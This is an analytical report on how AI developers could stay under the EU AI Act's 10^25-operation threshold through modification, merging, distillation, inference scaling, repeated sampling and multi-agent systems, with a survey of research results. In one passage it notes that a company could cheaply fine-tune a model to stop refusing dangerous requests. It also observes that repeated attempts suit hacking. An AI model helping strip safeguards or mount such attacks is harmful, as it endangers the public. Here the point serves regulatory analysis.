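A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 30-billion-parameter model, this threshold would be 9 × 10^23 operations.

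If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The new provider must document only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too, and the new provider takes on all the top-level duties.

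The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes companies that pass this test as exceptional. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposed a much lower figure for the United States, counting fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeded 15 percent of the original compute. It based this on evidence that performance rose by about 2 percent, a statistically significant increase, when fine-tuning reached 14.4 percent of that compute.

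A 2 percent gain hardly makes a different model, so that evidence does not show that the EU's figure is too high. Risk is a better reason to doubt the figure, because a company could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with far less than a third of the compute originally used to train it. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that company as a provider, but the company would have little reason to expect it.

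The rule also leaves a gap just above the threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. If the original developer had done this work, it would have had to notify the Commission. The second company has added only 22 percent, so on the indicative test it is not a provider, and the original developer is not responsible for changes that someone else makes. Apparently nobody has the top-level duties for the resulting model, although it is above 10^25. The same would be true of any addition to the original model between 1 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24.

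### Ten models just below the threshold

Suppose one company trains ten separate models, each with 100 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens each. Each model takes 9 × 10^24 operations by C = 6ND, just below the threshold. Together they take 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold. The Act has no test of a company's total training compute, so owning all ten does not put the company in the top level.

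If the company merges the ten into one set of parameters, it has to add up their compute, because under Annex A.1 of the guidelines "the training compute used to train the combined model weights should be included". The merged model counts as 9 × 10^25 operations, and merging just two would cross the threshold. The company could try to rebut the presumption and might well succeed, because a merged model can easily be no better than the models merged into it.

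Developers more often merge variants of a single base model, and the guidelines leave open whether to count the base's training compute once or once per variant. Suppose ten variants share a base that took 5 × 10^24 operations, and each received another 2 × 10^23. Counting the base once gives 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Counting it for every variant gives 5.2 × 10^25. Counting it once seems the better reading, because the developer trained the base only once.

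The answer is also less certain if an outsider downloads the ten models and merges them. Merging needs almost no training, so the outsider would use far less than a third of any original model's training compute. The guidelines do not settle whether the training of the other nine models counts toward the modification. If it does, the outsider has a model with systemic risk to report. Otherwise, the outsider is not a provider.

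The same annex treats distillation differently from merging, and lets providers leave out "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". If the company trains its tenth model on outputs of the first, the tenth model's total omits the 9 × 10^24 operations used to train the first, but includes the operations that the first model used to generate any unpublished training data.

Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^11 per token for a model of this size. The tenth model has 1 × 10^24 operations to spare before it reaches the threshold:

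1 × 10^24 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^12 tokens

The first model could therefore generate 5 trillion tokens, including discarded ones, before the tenth model exceeded the threshold. That is a third as many tokens as the tenth model's training data contains. If the company published the generated data, it would not have to count the operations used to generate it either.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* recommended that regulators account for a compute saving of up to about tenfold in reused models, including distilled ones. With the full allowance, the tenth model would count as 9 × 10^25. The Commission makes no such adjustment. It has good reason not to add a parent's entire compute, because every model distilled from a frontier model would then exceed the threshold, even one small enough to run on a phone. A tenfold adjustment would avoid this, since a model trained with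 10^23 operations would count as 10^24. But regulators would have to trace the training data, as they would have under New York's deleted distillation clause.

No rule adds up the compute when one product merely calls all ten models. The threshold applies to individual models, and the Commission regards each model as beginning with its own large initial training run. The guidelines discuss models inside larger products only to decide who the provider is and when the model has entered the EU market. Each of the ten therefore stays at 9 × 10^24 operations, however closely they work together. The threshold also excludes inference compute, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*.

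The company can therefore sell the combined abilities of all ten models without any top-level duties, unless the Commission designates at least one of them.

### Whether the rules on AI systems fill the gap

The Act also regulates AI systems, the finished products that contain models. A product that calls ten models is one system, so these rules could in principle cover the combination. But the Act classifies high-risk systems by their intended use and general-purpose models by their capabilities and potential impact, as Mondaq explains. A system for screening job applicants can be high-risk regardless of how much compute is involved. A general coding assistant built on ten models is normally not high-risk, even if someone could use it to attack a hospital's computers.

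This division comes from the Act's history. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated only uses. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, and others warned that the proposal did not address general-purpose models, whose risks did not depend on any single use. The negotiators eventually added duties for the models themselves. The same argument applies to a general-purpose combination of models, but the added rules cover only its components.

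The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Rules on telling people they are dealing with AI have applied since August 2026, but they do not require anyone to test for dangerous capabilities.

One of the 2026 amendments may help a little. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, now has sole responsibility for supervising certain systems built on general-purpose models. It can investigate and inspect them. If the company with ten models also sells the product that calls them, the office may see both the models and how they work together. But it would still be enforcing the existing duties, none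 of which requires the company to test the models together for danger.

### Designations and changes by late 2026

The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By late 2026 there appeared to be no public report that it had designated a model below 10^25 operations. *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should eventually appear there, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

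The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the first substantial amendments to the Act, and the threshold is still 10^25. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the article requires it to do so when the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art. No public proposal to change the figure seems to have appeared by late 2026.

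The Commission did designate ChatGPT in August 2026, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It qualified because it had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). That test applies regardless of the size or number of models behind a service. However, the resulting duties concern matters such as illegal content and the protection of minors, not a model's ability to help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

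Enforcement of the model rules is at an early stage. In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The questions did not imply that any company had broken the law. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a dangerous smaller model is also new. Its second regular meeting, on 23 November, was its first in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

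## Gaining capability without more training compute

A developer or user can make a model more capable while adding little or nothing to the compute that counts toward a threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, examines four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing existing models, expanding a model, and spending more compute on inference.

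### Fine-tuning, reuse and expansion

Fine-tuning mostly improves abilities the model already has, and the gains are largest on narrow tasks. Minerva, a language model that Google trained further on mathematics, performed considerably better than its base model with less than 10 percent extra compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a method that greatly improved performance with between 0.1 and 1 percent extra compute.

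The EU and California count a developer's own fine-tuning toward a model's training compute, but it adds little to the total. If fine-tuning adds 1 percent to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the model stays below the EU threshold, however much its capabilities improve.

In model reuse, an existing model helps to train a new one. Distillation is the usual form for language models, but some of the largest compute savings come from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, the new model learns from trained ones and may surpass them. One such model needed only about a tenth of the steps to match a model trained from scratch. Reincarnation builds on the results of earlier training runs. It cut the compute needed to match the earlier model by a factor of 10 to 15, and the compute needed to beat it by a factor of 2 to 5.

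To expand a model, a developer copies its trained parameters into part of a larger model, adds new parameters and continues training. The larger model learns faster than it would if trained from scratch. Different versions of the technique saved between 20 and 76 percent of the compute. If a model would take 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch, a 50 percent saving would reduce that to 7.5 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, but a 20 percent saving would leave it above the threshold, at 1.2 × 10^25.

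### The exchange rate between training and inference

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) uses "sequential scaling" to mean longer reasoning within one attempt and "parallel scaling" to mean separate attempts.

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a model that uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute usually performs like one with about 100 times its training compute. The gains usually level off after that, but they continue in mathematics and coding. In those areas, a model that uses 100,000 to 1 million times the usual inference compute performs like one with 1,000 to 10,000 times its training compute.

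These rates come from earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson, who were more cautious. Their paper, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), estimates that for most language tasks, increasing inference compute by one to two orders of magnitude would save only about one order of magnitude of training compute. They expected two orders of inference compute to save two to three orders of training compute only on tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts. The largest savings required that checking answers and making parallel attempts take few resources, which they had seen only in coding and formal mathematical proof. They had extrapolated that result well beyond their data and had low confidence in it. Where checking took many resources, repeated sampling could save at most one order of training compute, in exchange for about 1.45 orders of inference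 compute.

Toby Ord similarly estimates in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that using 10 times more inference compute often helps as much as using about 3 to 10 times more training compute.

Models designed to reason at length appeared after the 2023 estimates. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared their published test scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. The article gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders.

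At that rate, the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, trained with 2.7 × 10^24 operations, would need about 4.5 times as many tokens to match a model at the EU threshold and about 65 times as many to match one at California's.

The second estimate is doubtful, because the rate may not hold over such a wide range. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. Ansari suggests that enough inference might let a model trained with 10^24 operations do what would otherwise take 10^26. The reasoning-model data do not rule this out for some tasks, but they give little reason to expect it in general. The analysis did not cover repeated attempts, so it offers little evidence about them.

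### Repeated attempts

The earlier example of fifty attempts at a one-in-twenty chance follows a general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a task has a 1 percent chance of success, 69 attempts give a 50 percent chance of at least one success, and 229 give about 90 percent. A model that almost always fails at a task can therefore become fairly reliable at it by using a few hundred times the inference compute.

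Much of the current interest in this method goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which let models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. The paper measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one attempt. For Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, coverage of a set of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02 percent with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000.

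That is a large improvement, but the formula would give about 86 percent if every problem had the same 0.02 percent chance of being solved on each attempt. The result was lower because the problems differed in difficulty, and Gemma-2B had almost no chance on most of them. Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts.

Even if the model starts afresh on each attempt at a problem, a failure is evidence that the next attempt will fail too, because the model and the problem are the same. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) models the spread of success rates across questions, because putting a single estimate of p into the formula can give inaccurate predictions. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the slower improvement. On any one problem that the model can solve, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially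 with the number of attempts, but average performance across a set with many very hard problems improves much more slowly, following a power law.

Shared errors are a greater problem when a user averages answers than when the user looks for one success. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on questions requiring rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were worth only about 1.1 independent ones (30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906)). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

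### Picking out the success

A correct attempt is of little use if nobody can tell it from the wrong ones. Brown and colleagues showed that the benefit of repeated attempts depends heavily on the verifier, the method used to check them. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of a set of real software faults with one attempt and 56 percent with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43 percent. The verifier in this case was each project's own tests, which could identify a working fix.

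The mathematics problems in the same study had no such tests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct found a correct answer to 82.9 percent of them within 100 attempts and to 98.44 percent within 10,000. But when the researchers chose its final answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the highest accuracy that a user can then reach by taking an accepted answer, however many attempts the model makes:

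pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

If p is again 1 percent, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and only 1 percent of wrong ones, the limit is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0099), or about 50 percent. In 229 attempts, the verifier would accept an average of about two correct answers and two wrong ones, and the user could not tell which were correct.

Checking each answer several times does not always help, because the verifier accepts some wrong answers most of the time. In one constructed example from the same paper, using the majority verdict of many checks lowers the limit from 56.1 to 50 percent.

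Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem in practice. They used ordinary software tests to choose programs, then checked those programs with more thorough tests. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When they assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

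Repeated attempts therefore help most with tasks that give quick and clear feedback. Villalobos and Atkinson mention hacking as a possible example, since an intruder can often see whether an attempt has worked. Advice about making a weapon is harder to check without expertise and a laboratory. Real attempts can also have consequences that a benchmark leaves out. A failed intrusion may alert defenders, who can then block the next one.

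### Small models with extra inference in 2026

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reported that a small model could outperform one 14 times larger using the same total compute. This held only for problems the small model could already solve some of the time. Recent results are similar, with large gains where tests can check the answer and small ones elsewhere.

Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, compared coding models from the same Qwen family. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model eight attempts at each problem, used available tests to choose one, and judged it on separate tests. The small model scored 77.8 percent on one benchmark, where the 32-billion-parameter model scored 77.9 percent with a single attempt. The small model scored higher on the other three benchmarks. If both models were trained on the same amount of data, the smaller one used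 about 22 percent as much training compute as the larger one. Its eight attempts take about 1.75 times as much arithmetic as one attempt by the larger model, if the answers are equally long.

Those attempts can also run quickly on the right hardware. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it can use each read for several attempts at once. On the Nvidia chips in the study, the small model making eight attempts was 1.3 to 5.9 times faster than the large model making one.

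With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model still trailed the large one on two of the four benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model slightly beat the large one but solved only 27.5 percent of the problems.

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five low-cost models extra inference and compared them with a frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, answering once. On 100 programming problems, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B improved from 91 to 97 percent when it made two attempts and sample tests were used to choose between them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93 percent. Ruiloba Portilla uses an estimate of 4.9 × 10^24 operations for training GPT-OSS-120B, about half the EU threshold. An exempt model has therefore roughly equalled a frontier model on this kind of task, although several models scored above 90 percent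 and the problems may have been too easy to separate them.

The same model performed far worse when it had to take a series of actions. It completed 9 percent of tasks in simulated apps and none at a computer's command line. In the apps, extra inference reduced its score to 2 percent, mostly because it failed to complete the procedure. That result is better evidence about the procedure than about whether several good plans would have helped.

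The method of choosing which program to submit also affected the results. From the same sets of three programs, choosing with sample tests produced 453 correct submissions out of 500, while having the models judge their own programs produced 376. Much of the difference came from cases where the models returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues submitted the first available program in those cases, the models' total rose to 437.

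More time helps systems that already work well as agents. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving. But each further gain eventually required multiplying the token budget, and continuing one attempt, which at first worked better than starting again, lost that advantage.

### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). If the developer has full access to the teacher, the student can also learn the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

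The student can learn facts, style and ways of solving problems, but only if they appear in the teacher's outputs and the student is large enough to learn them. Ruiloba Portilla cites research that found that models below a critical size cannot learn rare, complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity. A student can therefore perform like its teacher on ordinary tests but lack the teacher's rarer skills.

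Pistillo and Villalobos assume that distillation reduces training compute tenfold, which may be too high. They base this partly on how much smaller distilled models (students) are than the models they learn from (teachers). TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT. But a smaller student is not necessarily as capable. In their comparison of models with equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold reduction. At that ratio, a distilled model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations would perform like an ordinary model at the EU threshold.

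A company could also train a teacher above the threshold, keep it in-house and sell only the student. Whether the company would avoid the frontier duties depends partly on whether regulators check models that never reach the market.

Distillation can turn inference into lasting capability. A developer can let a model reason at length, keep the best answers and train a successor of the same size to give them more directly. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of extra inference on governance depend on whether companies use it mainly in products or in training. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for repeated rounds of such training are in place, but found no direct evidence that companies are doing it. The cost of reaching a given score on one broad index has fallen about 73-fold a year, although other ways of calculating the rate give very different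 results.

### Algorithmic efficiency and a fixed threshold

Developers also find better ways to train models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* gives the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (C = 6ND), so a model of the same size would need less than a sixth of the compute.

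Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite field-wide estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. The table below applies both ends of that range to a capability that initially takes 10^26 operations.

| Years later | Operations needed if the requirement halves each year | Operations needed if it falls sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
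| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

The training compute needed for the capability falls below the EU threshold after about 3.3 years at the slow rate and 1.3 years at the fast one. A model the size of the 30-billion-parameter example could have the capability after a little over five years at the slow rate and about two years at the fast one.

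The range is wide because efficiency is hard to measure, and progress on one kind of task may not carry over to another. But even at the slow rate, a fixed threshold will eventually exempt models with capabilities that only frontier models once had.

### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between open-weight models and the frontier depends heavily on the task. The table compares Claude Opus 5.5 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of the five open-weight models that Yang and colleagues tested.

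| Task | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one attempt | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, best result with extra inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Competition mathematics | 95% | 77% | 87% |
| Tasks in simulated apps | 93% | 49% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 43% | 10% | 10% |

Extra inference closed more than half the gap in mathematics but hardly any of it in the two kinds of agent task. Someone who wanted a model to carry out a long operation alone would therefore have lost much more by using the open model than someone who wanted a short program. The researchers chose the five models for their low prices, so the best open-weight models may trail by less. There were also only 30 command-line tasks, and the scores do not measure how many months an open model would need to catch up.

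### Whether the gap or the level matters for harm

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds by pointing out that large models gain from such techniques too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every developer gets better performance from the same investment. The developer with the most compute reaches a new capability first and has advanced further by the time a smaller developer reaches it.

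The gap could even grow. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite the training compute of frontier models growing four to five times a year. Combined with better efficiency, that would equal 8 to 30 times more compute each year, compared with two to six times for a developer who stays just below a threshold. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that not every leading developer follows this trend.

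The risk of harm depends more on how capable exempt models are than on how far they trail the frontier, because the skill needed to cause harm on the scale described in California's statute does not rise just because the best models improve.

The gap still affects how well defenders can prepare. If they have access to stronger models and act in time, they may find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. This advantage is less useful against a biological weapon, because a better model cannot by itself produce and distribute a treatment.

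A gap also gives regulators some warning, since tests of frontier models can show what exempt models may be able to do later. If the leader uses ten times as much compute as a smaller developer, algorithmic progress alone would let the smaller developer match the leader's current capability in 1.3 to 3.3 years. Distillation and extra inference could shorten that period. Villalobos and Atkinson suggest using extra inference in the tests, so that evaluators see some capabilities before they become cheap enough for wide use.

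## Many small models working on one task

Repeated attempts by one model can only find answers that model can produce. A group of different models might do better, because one may know what another does not. Software can also split a long task among several models. Researchers have tried both approaches with models well below the frontier. The gains were large on some tasks, but on others the group did worse than one model working alone.

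### Models that rewrite one another's answers

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses six open-weight models in three layers. In the first layer, each model answers the user's request independently. Software then puts the six answers into a new prompt, with instructions to assess them critically and write a single better answer. In the second layer, all six models respond to that prompt. In the third, one of them, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, merges the six new answers into the final one. The system generates 13 answers per request, including the final one, and none of the models needs further training.

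The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 typical user requests. An evaluator built on GPT-4 compares each answer with one that GPT-4 wrote and estimates which is better, with a correction for length. The mixture scored 65.1 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the previous leader, and 51.3 percent for the best of the six models alone. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, the mixture scored 9.25 out of 10, barely ahead of GPT-4o at 9.19 and behind GPT-4 Turbo at 9.31.

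The six models each had at least 70 billion parameters, which was large for open models at the time. Still, by the formula C = 6ND, training even a 110-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold.

The system scored much higher when the last model wrote a new answer than when it only chose among the six drafts, which suggests that the final answer could be better than any of the drafts. But the evaluator judged which answer a user would prefer, and a merged answer can be preferred because it covers more points, even if it solves nothing that the individual models could not.

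### One good model instead of six different ones

Wang and colleagues attributed part of the gain to the diversity of the models. A two-layer version scored 61.3 percent using answers from six different models, compared with 56.7 percent using six answers from a single model.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Having the same Qwen model merge six answers from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the strongest of the original six models, scored 65.7 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for the two-layer mixture. They suspect that the earlier study had repeated a weaker model, and that study's tables support this. The earlier study's 56.7 percent matches the figure it gives for repeating Qwen1.5-110B-Chat. When it used WizardLM alone for the drafts, the score was 63.8 percent, higher than that of the six-model mixture.

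Mixing different models can worsen the result because weaker models lower the average quality of the drafts. Across more than 70 combinations, Li and colleagues found that quality and diversity both improved the result, but quality mattered more on all three of their benchmarks.

Those experiments used only small models: a general model with 7 billion parameters, a mathematics model of the same size, and a coding model. The researchers tried 13 mixtures, and the general model merged the answers in each.

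| Benchmark | Best single model, one answer | Best of the 13 mixtures | Six answers from the best model, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Predicting what a program does (CRUX) | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

In coding and mathematics, every mixture of models did worse than a single answer from the model specialized in that subject. In mathematics, performance dropped somewhat even when all six answers came from the specialist, if a model that was worse at mathematics merged them.

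The mixtures had a slight advantage when questions from all three benchmarks arrived together and the system had no information about which benchmark each came from. The best mixture averaged 60.0 percent, compared with 59.7 percent for six answers from the coding model, the best single model overall. But sending each question once to the right specialist would have averaged 61.7 percent, so for these small models, choosing the right one helped more than combining several.

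AlpacaEval also turned out to be a poor guide to capability. Li and colleagues list a single 9-billion-parameter model, tuned by its developers to give answers people prefer, at 76.7 percent, far above both the six-model mixture and GPT-4o. A model of that size was unlikely to be more capable than GPT-4o in general, so the mixture's higher score than GPT-4o on the same benchmark is weak evidence that exempt models can combine to match a frontier model.

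The reply also matters for how a law might count compute. A rule that added up the training compute of every model in a system would count six models in the original mixture but only two, WizardLM and Qwen, in the version that scored higher.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER. It divides a long task into the smallest possible steps and has a cheap model vote on each one, rather than trying to improve a single answer.

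The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Leading models usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which requires at most 63 moves, but their success rate falls to zero as more disks are added. They make few mistakes, but one wrong move ruins a long sequence.

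In MAKER, each call to the model handles one move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. Because the prompt doesn't include the full history of moves, it stays short however long the puzzle lasts.

For every move, the software asks the model repeatedly and accepts the first answer that leads every other answer by k votes. Suppose that each call is right with probability p and that all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which the wrong one wins. The winning side always has exactly k more votes, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The chance of accepting the right answer is therefore:

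1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If a task has s steps, all of them must succeed, so the chance of finishing without an error is:

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

The assumption about wrong answers is a cautious one. If wrong calls disagree with one another, the right answer wins more easily.

The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle with an error rate of 0.2 percent per call, or p = 0.998. With k = 1, the first answer is accepted, so there is effectively no voting.

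| Required lead, k | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps | Expected model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 10^912 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 99.2% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 99.998% | 4.2 million |

Tripling the number of calls makes success almost certain on a task that was practically impossible. The lead the system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a lead of k = 4, the same model would have a 99 percent chance of completing about 600 million steps.

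Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with k = 3 and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a low-cost model without extended reasoning, and every move was correct. On single moves, relatively small models erred about as often as more advanced reasoning models. Of the open-weight models compared, gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, so users might be able to run a similar system on a model they can download.

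### What the puzzle supplied

MAKER had several advantages on the Towers of Hanoi that a real project usually lacks, starting with a plan. Every prompt explained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, and the researchers decided in advance what counted as a step. They describe this as a test of execution rather than insight, which is the ability to think of a plan. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, so the achievement was making language models reliable rather than solving a new problem.

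The position of the disks was also a complete description of the problem. In a software project or a laboratory, a worker taking over halfway needs to know what others have tried and why they chose their approach, and much of that may not fit in a short message.

Votes were easy to count because each position had one correct next move under the strategy, and answers could be checked for an exact match. Two good paragraphs or program repairs rarely match word for word, so a system that voted on them would need another model to decide which answers were equivalent, and that model would also make mistakes.

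The errors were also close to independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice. This rules out a strong tendency to fail on the same moves, but the test could easily have missed a few rare moves that the model often gets wrong. The full run included some of these, one of which took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce repeated errors, the software discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. With more lenient rules, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than they would be if errors were independent.

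Errors can be far less independent elsewhere. The small models' thirty numerical estimates, for example, were worth little more than one, so voting would have helped very little. A single bad step can also make the whole system fail. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time on one step and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of passing that step from 40 to 23 percent.

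Meyerson and colleagues have begun to relax the first condition. In preliminary experiments, they used some calls to the model to propose ways of dividing a problem and others to vote on the proposals. The results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but multiplication also has a known method and one right answer.

They also present the design as safer than a single powerful model, because developers can restrict and audit small agents that each see one step. That holds for an operator who wants to be careful, but it is less reassuring when a user runs downloaded models and doesn't intend to audit them.

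### When more agents help and when they get in the way

Most practical tasks require models to search, use tools and react to what they find. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks of such tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and total budget.

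The teams had four designs. In the first, agents worked independently and software joined their reports. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The table shows how the success rates of the worst and best designs differed from a single agent's on five of the benchmarks, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

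| Task | Single agent's success rate | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. Crafting an object in the game Minecraft is harder to divide because each action depends on the last. A single agent built one object in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both facts were immediately available, and used up its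 budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This makes the contrast between finance and Minecraft harder to interpret, because the single agent was below that level in finance and above it in Minecraft. A lower success rate also did not guarantee that a team would help. On the sixth benchmark, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line, a single agent succeeded only 34.4 percent of the time, yet teams with a coordinator did 19.2 percent worse. The 45 percent figure is best treated as a rule of thumb, because the effect behind it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks.

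Independent teams did badly on several tasks, but they did not test MAKER's method, because the software that joined their reports did not compare or vote on them. One agent's mistake therefore went straight into the result. Designs in which a coordinator or other agents checked the work reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7 percent. In finance, where numbers are easy to check, the reduction was 31.4 percent.

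The equal budgets also limit what the study implies about exempt models. Each extra agent left less compute for the others. Holding the total fixed is the right comparison for a company that wants to spend its money well, but laws that exempt small models do not limit how much inference compute people use, so someone willing to pay could give every agent a full budget. The study shows that dividing a budget among agents often fails, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when total compute grows with the number of agents.

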